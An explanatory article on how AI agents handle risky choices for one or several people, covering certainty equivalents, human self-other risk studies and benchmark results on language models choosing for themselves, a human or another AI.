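# How AI Agents Choose Risky Options on Behalf of Several People

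## Risk, payoffs and principals

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks such as booking, buying, negotiating or investing with little supervision. Many of these tasks involve risk. An agent booking a flight can choose an expensive refundable fare or a cheaper nonrefundable one, and an agent managing savings can hold cash or buy shares. A person on whose behalf the agent chooses is its *principal*, and anyone who receives the payoff is a *beneficiary*, whether or not they asked for the choice. Usually the principal is also the beneficiary. But when an agent chooses flood insurance for a landlord, the choice also determines what the tenants get back after a flood, so they are beneficiaries even though they are not principals.

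Instructions rarely settle how much risk the agent should take. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a principal cannot specify her preferences in advance for every decision a model will face, so the model's default attitude to risk applies where she has not. Knowing what she wants and what the odds are is not enough to tell the agent how much risk she would accept. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate this with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as highly as dinner at an old one, and both put the chance of getting a table at the new one at about 50%. Nate tries the new restaurant and Kate books the old one, so an assistant that knew only their rankings and the odds could not serve them both.

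### A gamble against a sure amount

The example used from here on is a choice between two options. One is a *lottery*, meaning an option with stated payoffs and probabilities: it pays 100 or 0 with equal chance. The other pays 40 for certain. The lottery's *expected value* is its average payoff, each payoff weighted by its probability:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

The 50 is the average payoff over many plays, and nobody receives that amount from a single play. Someone who takes the sure 40 gives up 10, on average, in exchange for certainty.

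How much a person would give up depends on her *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that she finds exactly as good as the lottery. Say Kate's is 35 and Nate's is 45. Kate takes the 40, because it beats 35, and Nate takes the gamble. Both are *risk-averse*, since both certainty equivalents lie below 50. A *risk-neutral* chooser has a certainty equivalent of exactly 50, and a *risk-seeking* one would turn down a sure 50, and perhaps a sure 60, to play. The *risk premium* is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent: 15 for Kate, 5 for Nate, zero for the risk-neutral, negative for the risk-seeking. (Some authors subtract the other way round, so that a negative number means risk aversion.)

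One choice therefore gives little information about a chooser's certainty equivalent. It is at most 40 if the chooser takes the 40, and at least 40 if the chooser takes the gamble. Taking the gamble is equally consistent with Nate, a risk-neutral chooser and a reckless one, so researchers who record only how often a chooser gambled cannot tell the three apart.

Risk neutrality can also require indifference between two gambles when most people would strongly prefer one of them. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so a strictly risk-neutral chooser has no preference between them.

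### Finding the point where a chooser switches

Experimenters commonly measure a certainty equivalent with a *price list*. They hold the gamble fixed and raise the sure amount row by row, from 10 to 90 in steps of 10. Kate prefers the gamble to 10, 20 and 30 and takes the sure amount from 40 upward, so her certainty equivalent is between 30 and 40. Nate switches one row later, so his is between 40 and 50. The list gives an interval rather than a point, and narrowing it requires smaller steps.

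The method can also vary the lottery instead of the sure amount. *How to reveal people's preferences* (Csermely and Rabas, 2017) puts nine versions of the method into one format. Some vary the lottery's high or low payoff, and others vary its probabilities. The most cited version, from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, offers a choice between two lotteries. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, option B pays $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of the higher payoff rises by 10 percentage points with each row. In the first row, A is worth $1.17 more on average. By the fifth row, B is worth more, so a risk-neutral chooser switches to B there and a risk-averse one switches further down.

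Switch points should be interpreted carefully because the design of the list can change them. In *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found that deleting some rows from Holt and Laury's list systematically lowered measured risk aversion. Holt and Laury avoided asking for buying and selling prices because the framing of a pricing task can dramatically change the risk attitude it implies.

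The method carries over to language models with a few changes. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses the running example at one-fifth scale. The model chooses between a gamble that pays 20 tokens (play money) or 0 with equal chance and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. In the stability tests, Mikaelson and colleagues put each of the eleven rows to the model 50 times, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. They then fitted a smooth curve to the share of sure choices in each row and took the point where it crossed 50% as the certainty equivalent. A chooser that gambles against a sure 9 and takes a sure 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 by this method, so they treat 9.5, not 10, as risk neutral.

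Format also affected the early OpenAI models in the tests. They came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the rows together rather than one at a time, or when they could write out their reasoning rather than answer without explanation. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that these formats make the expected value easier to compute.

Risk premiums, as a percentage of expected value, are not directly comparable between gambles with different spreads. A lottery that pays 60 or 40 has the same expected value, 50, as one that pays 100 or 0. But no sensible chooser would value the first below 40, so its risk premium cannot exceed 20% of the expected value, while the second's can reach 100%. When gambles differ in spread, Mikaelson and colleagues therefore report where the certainty equivalent falls between the worst payoff (0) and the best (1). Kate's certainty equivalent of 35 becomes 0.35,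 and 0.5 means risk neutrality whatever the unit. This measure works for gambles with even odds, which is what they tested. Rare disasters and long shots would need a different one.

### When the next unit of money matters less

A person can have a low certainty equivalent without disliking risk as such. Most people get more out of their first $50 than their second, because they meet their most pressing needs first. The idea goes back to a puzzle that Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected value is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg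 Paradox*, Bernoulli's answer was to calculate expected *utility* instead of expected money, where utility is the worth of a payoff to the person who gets it. Money has decreasing marginal utility, meaning that each further dollar is worth a little less than the one before.

The square root of the payoff, which Gabriel Cramer had proposed for the same puzzle ten years earlier, is a convenient stand-in for utility. The payoffs of 100 and 0 then have utilities of 10 and 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 5. A sure 25 also has a utility of 5, so the certainty equivalent is 25, and the risk premium is 25 as well. A sure 40 has a utility of about 6.3, so a chooser with this utility function maximises expected utility by taking it and declining the gamble. She does so because the first 25 adds as much to her utility as the next 75.

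Another chooser might value every unit of money equally and still arrive at 25, by giving the better half of the lottery a weight of one quarter instead of one half, as theories such as risk-weighted expected utility permit. Nobody could tell the two choosers apart from this lottery alone, but their preferences would differ if each had another 1,000 in savings. If the square root applies to total wealth, the first chooser's certainty equivalent rises to about 49.4, so she now prefers the gamble to the sure 40. The second chooser's stays at 25. An agent acting for both that had recorded only a certainty equivalent of 25 would now choose wrongly for the first, though still correctly for the second.

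The same arithmetic shows that decreasing marginal utility can explain only part of people's caution. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if decreasing marginal utility alone made someone cautious over small bets at a wide range of wealth levels, that person would have to be absurdly cautious over large ones. Mikaelson and colleagues do not separate the two sources of caution in language models, so their certainty equivalents, like most in this field, reflect both.

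### Who bears the payoff

So far, the gamble has involved only one person. When an agent acts for several principals, "100 or 0 with equal chance" can describe quite different situations.

| Arrangement | What happens if the agent gambles | Chance of a lower total than the sure option gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bears the payoff | The agent gets 100 or 0 | 50% |
| One other person bears it | That person gets 100 or 0 and the agent gets nothing either way | 50% |
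| Ten people share one draw | One coin decides for everybody: all get 100 or all get 0 | 50% |
| Ten people have separate draws | Ten coins: each person gets 100 or 0 independently of the rest | 17% |

Each of the ten people faces the same lottery whether the draw is shared or separate, but the risk to the group differs. If one coin decides for everyone, the group has an even chance of ending up with nothing. If each person has a separate coin, that chance is one in 1,024, and the total falls below the 400 that ten sure payments would give only if fewer than four people win. However, separate coins almost always produce both winners and losers, while a single coin leaves everyone equal.

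Pooling widens the difference between separate draws and a shared one. Suppose all ten people have square-root utility and agree to split their winnings equally. With ten separate draws, each person's certainty equivalent rises from 25 to about 48.6, and all of them should now want the gamble they would have refused alone. Pooling does nothing with one shared draw, because everyone wins or loses together. An agent that treats ten separate gambles like one shared gamble can therefore make the wrong choice even if it judges everyone's attitude to risk correctly.

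The arrangement also determines whether disagreement is a problem. If Kate and Nate have separate draws, the agent can take the 40 for her and the gamble for him. If they share one draw, the same choice applies to both, so one of them will not get the option they prefer. Rules for combining preferences address this second case.

### Deciding, advising, predicting and sharing

An agent *decides* for someone when its choice settles the matter, and *advises* when the person can still refuse. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish agents from chatbots in this way, because a chatbot's effects pass through a person who acts on the information or ignores it. If an adviser recommends the gamble to Kate, she can turn it down and take her 40, but if an agent decides for her, its error affects her directly. A model's recommendations are therefore only indirect evidence of what it would do with the authority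 to act.

Predicting a person's choice is a different task again, and a prediction succeeds if it matches what the person chooses. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared language models' simulations of people's choices in a series of lotteries with the choices those people had actually made. Whether a good decision on someone's behalf must also match what they would choose is an ethical question. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whether someone who chooses for others must defer to their attitude to risk or may apply another reasonable one. A model could correctly predict that Nate would gamble and still, on some views, do right by taking the 40 for him.

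Experiments do not always separate choosing for someone from predicting what that person would choose. Mikaelson and colleagues ask a model to choose on behalf of a human by estimating that person's preferences. If the model then takes the sure amount more often, the choice alone does not show whether it is being more careful with another person's money or only predicting that people are cautious.

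A *co-owner* shares in the outcome. If a fund manager receives a tenth of whatever the client receives, her choice about a gamble reflects her own interests as well as her concern for the client. The same is true of two software agents in a game with a joint payoff. Results from such games are relevant to cooperation and bargaining, but they cannot show how an agent chooses when it has nothing at stake.

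### A language model as the chooser

Laboratory studies compare what people choose for themselves with what they choose for someone else, and the experimenter can pay out real money in both cases. Nobody pays a language model. In their base prompt, Mikaelson and colleagues tell the model that "YOU" are playing a choice game and must assess which option is better for "YOU"; in other versions, the tokens go to a human or to another AI system. Nobody receives any tokens, and the experimenters don't try to persuade the model that anyone will. Any difference between the model's choices for itself and for a person is therefore a difference between its answers to two differently worded prompts. An experimenter could pay a real person according to the model's choice, but there is no agreed way to pay the model.

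"Choice" needs a gloss of its own. Buchanan and Foster require the model to answer with a single unit of text, the label of an option. Before it answers, the model computes a score for every unit in its vocabulary, and a fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities. If only the labels A and B are in play, with scores a and b, then

P(A) = exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ))

where τ, the *temperature*, is a setting that controls how random the output is. If A's score is higher by 1, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule has exactly the form of a standard economic model of human choice, in which people pick whichever option has the highest utility after a random disturbance. That licenses researchers to estimate a model's attitude to risk with the tools they use on people. It does not show that any outcome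 matters to the model.

A model can rank options consistently without having a steady attitude to risk. All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task were risk-averse and ranked the options consistently. But moving an option to another place in the menu, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Such a change can flip the choice when a model is nearly indifferent, which is the point a price list is used to measure.

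Even a steady certainty equivalent doesn't show where a model's attitude to risk comes from. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish a model's own attitude, if it has one, from one it adopts by imitating or anticipating its users. They consider bets about money especially poor at separating the two, because training text contains so much about how people respond to such bets.

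## Whether people take less risk for others than for themselves

Language models may learn their attitude to risk partly from human text, so human behaviour is the natural comparison. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have studied the *self-other difference*, the difference between the risks people take for others and for themselves. In experiments, people are more cautious for others than for themselves in medical decisions and less cautious in decisions about dating, with almost no difference on average in decisions about money.

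### A stag hunt played for oneself and for a pair

One influential experiment did find more caution, and DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026), in *The Role of Responsibility in AI’s Strategic Risk-Taking*, have repeated it with language models in place of people. The original comes from Charness and Jackson (2007), in *The Role of Responsibility in Strategic Risk-Taking*, whose journal version appeared in 2009. They used a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. Two players choose at the same time, and each receives the following number of points:

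| | Other side plays Stag | Other side plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| You play Stag | 9 | 1 |
| You play Hare | 8 | 8 |

Hare is the safe option because it pays 8 whatever the other side does. Stag is a gamble on the other side's choice. If the other side plays Stag with probability p, the expected value of playing Stag is

9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

This is more than 8 only if p is greater than 7/8. A risk-neutral player stands to gain 1 point or lose 7, so she needs to be more than 87.5% sure of the other side. A risk-averse player needs to be even more sure.

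Charness and Jackson had 96 students in Santa Barbara play a stag hunt for themselves, and 48 of them also played for a pair. In the pair version, both players had an anonymous partner who received the same payoff but had no say. Each version lasted 15 rounds against the same opponent, and players saw the result after every round. Charness and Jackson paid out one random round from each version at 30 cents a point, so a successful stag hunt earned 30 cents more than hunting hare, and a failed one earned $2.10 less.

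Players chose Stag, the risky option, 61.2% of the time for themselves and 43.9% of the time for a pair. Of the 48 people who played both versions, 32 behaved much the same in each, 14 took the risk more often for themselves, and 2 took it more often for the pair, so the drop came from a minority. One person's 15 choices are not independent, which weakens the evidence for an overall difference. When Charness and Jackson adjusted for this, the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.050).

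Researchers have suggested three reasons why people might take less risk for others. Deciders may want to avoid blame, even from a partner who cannot speak to them. They may think they like risk more than most people do, and so choose something safer for a stranger. Or they may have learned that people in positions of responsibility should be careful. There is some evidence against the second explanation, because people who said they liked to gamble were no more likely to change their play. However, nobody measured what deciders believed about their partners.

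A fourth cause is also possible. In the pair version, both deciders were responsible for a partner, so a player who expected her opponent to become more careful had a reason to switch to Hare even if her own attitude to risk stayed the same. That expectation would have been correct, since the published counts imply that a player who chose Stag met another Stag 92% of the time in the first version and 85% in the pair version. Stag and Hare earn the same on average when this rate is 87.5%, so Stag earned slightly more than Hare when people played for themselves (8.4 points) and slightly less when they played for a pair (7.8 points). Some of the extra caution may therefore have been a sensible response to a more cautious opponent.

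### The same question with stated odds

A lottery with stated odds involves no opponent. In *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk*, Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2015) offered students in Munich choices such as a sure €6 or an even chance of €12 or nothing, which have the same expected value. Some students chose only for themselves, while others chose for themselves and a passive stranger who received the same amount. Among those choosing only for themselves, 75% took the sure €6.

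Pahlke and colleagues found that responsibility for a stranger raised the share of safe choices by about 8 percentage points when the options involved only gains. For losses, such as a sure loss of €6 against an even chance of losing €12 or nothing, their estimates imply a drop of about 3 points. A second experiment varied the chance of winning. Responsibility again made people more cautious when a gain was likely, but it made them take more risk when a gain was unlikely. People choosing for themselves already tend to play safe with likely gains and gamble on unlikely ones, so responsibility seems to have exaggerated their existing tendencies. Pahlke and colleagues take this as evidence against a general shift toward caution.

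In both of these experiments, the decider shared in the payoff. Results are also mixed when the decider has nothing at stake. Pahlke and colleagues cite two such studies with similar set-ups. Reynolds and colleagues found more risk aversion, and Chakravarty and colleagues found less.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. To make them comparable, it divides each difference between two groups by the spread of individual choices, which gives an effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others*, gathered 78 effect sizes from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. They included only studies in which people actually chose for someone else, and left out advice and predictions. In their results, a positive number means more risk for others:

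| Decisions | Number of effect sizes | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All studies (one effect per study) | 49 | 0.01 |
| Relationships | 9 | 0.55 |
| Medical | 15 | −0.27 |
| Money, gains only | 24 | 0.16 |
| Money, gains with a possible loss | 18 | −0.02 |
| Money, losses only | 12 | −0.26 |

The overall average is close to zero because opposite effects cancel out. People took more risk for others than for themselves in decisions about relationships, and less in medical decisions. In decisions about money, they took less risk for others when facing losses and perhaps slightly more when facing gains, although the result for gains just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

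Some rows in the table are weaker evidence than they look. All the relationship studies used or adapted scenarios from a single 2003 paper, so the largest effect in the table may be specific to them. Nearly all the money studies involved two- or three-digit sums. Every pure-loss result comes from a money study, so the effects of decision type and framing cannot be fully separated. In the money studies, the self-other difference was about the same whether the payoffs were real or hypothetical, which is useful for comparison with language models because they are not paid.

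An earlier meta-analysis, Pavel Atanasov's *Risk preferences in choices for self and others* (2015), found a different overall result. It pooled 28 effects from 18 studies with 4,784 participants. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*, people were on average more cautious for others than for themselves, with an effect of 0.15. Atanasov's signs are reversed, so a positive number here means more caution for others. The effect was 0.33 when losses were possible and −0.06, indistinguishable from zero, when the choice involved only gains.

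The two meta-analyses agree about losses more than their averages suggest. But Atanasov combined all choices with a possible loss, while Batteux and colleagues separated pure losses from mixed gambles, which can end in a gain or a loss. For mixed gambles over money, they found no difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others. An investment is usually a mixed gamble, so Atanasov's estimate of 0.33 is a poor guide to how people invest for others. Batteux and colleagues also note that the extra caution Atanasov found appeared only in medical decisions.

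The third meta-analysis, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found an average difference of only 0.10, according to Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025). Mayiwar adds that studies of high-stakes hypothetical scenarios had found much larger effects of the opposite sign, between −0.66 and −0.78.

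Mayiwar then looked for such effects among people who make decisions for others at work. The four preregistered experiments had 1,337 participants, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders. Each participant chose between a safe and a risky plan, either for themselves or for a client or colleague, in scenarios about pensions, layoffs or pay. The experiments found no consistent self-other difference, but in all four, participants took more risk when the same outcomes were described as losses rather than gains. Each experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4, and the largest could detect one of 0.25. The results therefore count against the big effects in earlier scenario studies, but the experiments could easily have missed a difference of 0.10.

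### Emotion, norms and responsibility

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why the difference changes direction.

One explanation is that people feel less emotion when the outcome falls on someone else. People may refuse gambles over gains partly because they dread ending up with nothing, and accept gambles over losses partly because a sure loss is painful. If these feelings are weaker when choosing for others, the decider should be closer to risk neutral, taking more risk for them over gains and less over losses. If Kate's certainty equivalent for a gamble on 100 or 0 were 35 when choosing for herself and 42 when choosing for a stranger, she would take a sure 40 over the gamble for herself but choose the gamble for the stranger.

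A second explanation is that people follow social norms when they decide for others, choosing whatever their society approves of in that situation, whereas for themselves they also weigh many other considerations. This account makes no general prediction about gains and losses, and it risks being circular unless researchers measure the norm separately. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) measured it in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* by asking 309 students what they would do in various dilemmas and what their ideal selves would do. In scenarios about physical safety, the students picked the risky action 43% of the time for their actual selves and 30% for their ideal selves. In scenarios about romance, the figures were 34% and 63%, so the students apparently admired caution about safety but risk-taking in romance.

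A different group of 270 students decided for themselves, decided for a friend, or predicted what the friend would decide. They took less risk for the friend than for themselves in the safety scenarios and more in the romantic ones, as the theory predicts. But their predictions of the friend's choices did not differ from the choices students made for themselves. In a second experiment, on public health, students predicted that a friend would take more risk than they would, but still chose less risk for the friend. Stone and colleagues therefore argue that people do not decide for others by predicting what those others would choose. Earlier work by the same group found that people place no social value on taking risks with money, so the theory predicts little difference between financial choices for oneself and for a friend.

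The third explanation is responsibility, which has two versions with different predictions. In the first, deciders mainly want to avoid being held responsible for a bad outcome, so they should take less risk for others over both gains and losses, and the effect should grow with the stakes. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes the second, which is based on credit and blame. A decider who picks a sure gain can take credit for it, and one who picks a sure loss has clearly caused it, while a loss from a gamble is partly bad luck. Deciders should therefore favour sure gains and avoid sure losses when choosing for others. Two studies in that paper found that people took less risk for others than for themselves over gains.

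| Explanation | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker emotion | More risk for others | Less risk for others |
| Social norms | Depends on what people approve of | Depends on what people approve of |
| Responsibility: avoid bad outcomes | Less risk for others | Less risk for others |
| Responsibility: credit and blame | Less risk for others | More risk for others |

The money results in the 2019 meta-analysis best fit the emotional account, while those of Pahlke and colleagues fit the account based on credit and blame. This may be because the studies differed in who received the payoff. Pahlke's deciders had the same money at stake as their partners, so they had no emotional distance from the outcome, and only responsibility changed.

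In *Do we become more cautious for others when large amounts of money*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney tested the emotional account against one based on responsibility. They expected emotional distance to dominate at low stakes and responsibility to make people cautious at high stakes. In each choice, the sure amount equalled the expected value of the gamble. In the first experiment, 120 people imagined sums of up to either £100 or £1,000,000. They took more risk for a stranger than for themselves over gains (an effect of 0.35) and showed no difference over losses. The second experiment, with 276 people, used bonus payments and sums of up to £10 or £50, and found the same pattern.

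In the two experiments combined, participants took more risk for others than for themselves with the larger sums (0.27) and showed no difference with the smaller ones. Responsibility predicts the opposite. The emotional account is right about gains in these experiments but wrong about losses. The evidence on high stakes is limited because nobody stood to lose a large sum. The million pounds was imaginary, and the largest sum in the paid experiment was £50.

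*Antisocial motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience* reports two experiments in which people learned the odds of a gamble by sampling. They were more cautious for others than for themselves only when the gamble had the higher expected value, so their caution cost the recipient money on average. Only participants whose other choices identified them as antisocial did this, so a safe choice for someone else is not always a sign of concern for them.

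### Choosing for several people at once

Few experiments put people in the position of an agent with several principals. Only 5 of the 78 effect sizes in the 2019 meta-analysis involved choices for a group. The closest study is *The Impact of the Level of Responsibility on Choices under Risk*, in which Eijkelenboom, Rohde and Vostroknutov varied how many people received the payoff. Each of 120 students in Maastricht completed four price lists of the Holt and Laury type: one for themselves alone, one for themselves and one other person, one for themselves and three others, and one completed jointly with a second decision-maker, for the two of them and three others. Everyone affected by a choice received the same amount.

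Because each person completed every version, the experiment could detect changes that would not show up in an average. Suppose most people make six safe choices before switching. If one person makes eight alone but seven for a group, and another goes from four to five, the average stays at six. Yet both have moved toward the *modal preference*, which is the most common preference in the group but not necessarily that of a majority.

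Eijkelenboom and colleagues found that when the number of other people rose from one to three, risk-averse deciders chose riskier options and risk-seeking deciders chose safer ones. Adding just one other person had at most a weak effect. They also had to rule out chance, because someone who happens to answer very cautiously on one list will usually answer less cautiously on the next. To see how much movement to expect without any responsibility for others, they had 72 other students complete all four lists for themselves alone.

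They attribute the shift to blame avoidance, reasoning that people are blamed least when they choose what the recipients would have chosen. But the recipients were anonymous, so deciders could only guess what they wanted. Such guesses may not always matter, since *Decision makers use social information to update their preferences* found that people used information about others to revise their own preferences, but still chose for others as they did for themselves.

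The joint decisions come closest to choosing for people with known, differing attitudes. The two deciders could chat online and had to agree on all ten choices, so each learned something about what the other wanted. Joint choices moved further toward the modal preference than individual choices did and clustered more closely around it. Compromise alone could produce some of that clustering, since a cautious person and a bold one who have to agree will often settle somewhere in between, whatever they think the three recipients who had no say would want.

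## What language models do when the payoff falls on someone else

A model's choices for another person are hard to interpret unless we know how it gambles when the prompt names nobody in particular. This baseline varies widely between models, and much of the variation seems to come from training.

### How models treat a gamble by default

*Reasoning models* have had extra training in working through problems, often mathematical ones, before they answer. Conversational models answer more directly. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models of both kinds and 360 people the same choices between two lotteries. They compared the answers with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the lottery with the higher expected value.

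The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose much as this imaginary chooser would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlations for four leading conversational models were below 0.5. The conversational models' choices also changed when Ge and colleagues swapped the order of the lotteries, described payoffs as losses rather than gains, or asked for an explanation, but these changes had little effect on the reasoning models. Neither kind of model chose much like the people. The people's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the imaginary chooser's, probably because the experiment used lotteries on which people tend to depart from expected value.

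Researchers can compare versions of openly released models that differ mainly in their training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model, and two other model families showed the same difference. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is probably the main cause. They used only three basic pairs of lotteries, so their evidence that models fall into these two groups is stronger than their evidence about how either group would treat other gambles.

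The researchers also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. All the leading models then followed expected value less closely, and the drop was much larger for the conversational models. Agents will often have a record of past results rather than stated odds, so tests that state the odds may make models look more consistent than they would be in practice.

A cautious answer can also have little to do with an attitude to risk. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play Bernoulli's coin game, whose expected value is infinite. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 named a finite price, and the median was $10, close to the low prices people give. Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an expected value of $21, and 26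 models bid that amount. But the shortened game can never pay more than the original, so anyone who would pay only $10 for the original should pay no more for this one. The models seem to have calculated the expected value when it was finite, and otherwise to have named a price that sounded reasonable. Asking them to answer as a human often lowered their bids but left most of this pattern in place.

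Training a model to behave well can make it more cautious. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) further trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Most of the model's responses were risk-neutral before this training, and 98% were risk-averse after it. The retrained model also put less money into a stock-market fund and more into Treasury notes, and instructions to love risk did not easily reverse the change.

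In one of Ouyang and colleagues' tasks, a model chooses how much of $10 to put into an asset that is equally likely to double the stake or lose it. The expected gain is zero, so a risk-neutral investor is indifferent between amounts and a risk-averse one should invest nothing. The amounts can therefore show that one model is more cautious than another, but not what either model's certainty equivalent is. It is also unclear how far the result applies to current models. Developers now routinely train commercial models to be helpful and harmless, yet most of the 2026 models discussed below are close to risk neutral. Either this training no longer has the effect that Ouyang and colleagues found, or other training offsets it.

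Models may still differ much less from one another than people do. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), Sun, Min and colleagues compared six models with 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone through wind, assigning urgency to a hospital patient, and investing a portfolio. Each participant, human or model, rated the danger from 0 to 100 and then acted, so Sun and colleagues could separate how dangerous a situation seemed from how boldly the participant responded. The people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models fell in a narrow band near the human average. Some of this difference is expected, because six people would also span a narrower range than 100.

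The six models ranked in the same order of boldness in the medical and investment tasks, so a model's attitude to risk may carry over from money to a patient's health. In the drone task, Grok 4 went from most cautious to boldest, while the other five kept their order. No task had both a version in which the model bore the outcome and one in which a person did.

### The same gamble for a model, a human and another AI

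The Rethink Priorities benchmark makes that comparison. Mikaelson and colleagues gave nine models the choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which has an expected value of 10, and a sure number of tokens. In one version the model chose for itself. In the other two it chose for a human or for another language model, by estimating what that beneficiary would prefer. The certainty equivalents, in tokens, were:

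| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

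As before, a score of 9.5 counts as risk neutral because the sure amounts rise in steps of one token. A risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either option when the sure amount is 10 tokens, so it scores 9.5 if it takes the sure amount there and 10.5 if it gambles. Llama's score of 10.44 when choosing for itself is therefore weak evidence that it seeks risk, and its drop to 9.58 when choosing for a human may reflect little more than different choices at 10 tokens.

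The drops for Kimi, GLM and Opus are too large for that. On this scale, the running example of 100 or nothing against a sure 40 becomes 20 or nothing against a sure 8. Kimi and Opus would take that gamble for themselves. For a human, Kimi would usually take the 8 and Opus would be almost indifferent. Both give up about a fifth of the expected value to spare the person the risk, while GPT-5.6 Sol gives up none, whoever receives the payoff.

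Five of the nine models distinguished between beneficiaries, and all five were most cautious for the human. Mikaelson and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to be risk-averse and a model that takes their preferences into account should choose more cautiously for them. The result differs from how people choose for one another. The token gamble involves only gains, and in the 2019 meta-analysis, people choosing between gains took, if anything, slightly more risk for others than for themselves. The models' caution looks more like a prediction that the human would prefer the safer option.

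Comparing a model's choices for a human with its choices for itself can also mislead, because a model may be unusually bold when it is the named beneficiary. Mikaelson and colleagues ran a separate set of gambles in dollars with no beneficiary. On a scale where 0 is the worst payoff and 1 the best, Opus had a certainty equivalent of 0.45 for a double-or-nothing gamble with an expected value of $4. That is about the same as for its own tokens (0.46) and higher than for a human's (0.40), so naming a human made Opus more cautious. GLM took the least risk with no beneficiary (0.34), more for a human (0.42) and the most for itself (0.48).

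Four models showed no reliable difference between beneficiaries. Mikaelson and colleagues take this kind of insensitivity as a sign of strong commitment to maximising expected value. That is plausible for GPT-5.6 Sol, which behaves the same way in most of their other tests, but less so for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. On some bare dollar gambles, Qwen accepted every sure amount offered, even the lowest, so its 9.50 in the token game cannot reflect a general policy.

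### What the tokens buy

Plain tokens are worth nothing, so Mikaelson and colleagues next told the models what the tokens would be worth to whoever received them. For a human, each token was worth $10. For the model itself or another AI, more tokens meant either more processors or stronger "steering" of future responses toward helpful behaviour. The models' choices shifted reliably in 20 of the 42 usable comparisons with plain tokens, and 18 of those shifts were toward caution.

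Some differences appeared only when the tokens stood for dollars. Gemini became 0.67 tokens more cautious for a human. DeepSeek and Sonnet, which had treated all beneficiaries alike with plain tokens, became 0.35 and 0.25 tokens more cautious. Kimi became 0.39 tokens less cautious, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not change. Seven models were more cautious with a human's money than with their own plain tokens, by between 0.27 tokens (Sonnet) and 1.42 (Kimi).

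When its tokens determined steering, Opus was almost as cautious for itself as for a human. Its certainty equivalent for itself fell by 1.06, to about 8.0, compared with about 7.9 for a human receiving money. Perhaps Opus is careful with any payoff that seems to matter, and mentioning a human is enough to make plain tokens seem to matter. This explanation does not work for Gemini, which became more cautious for the human but not when processors or steering were at stake.

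### Larger sums

In a separate test, Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million. The gamble always paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, and the prompt described "you" as the one who would receive the money. Risk premiums as a percentage of expected value were roughly:

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
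| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |

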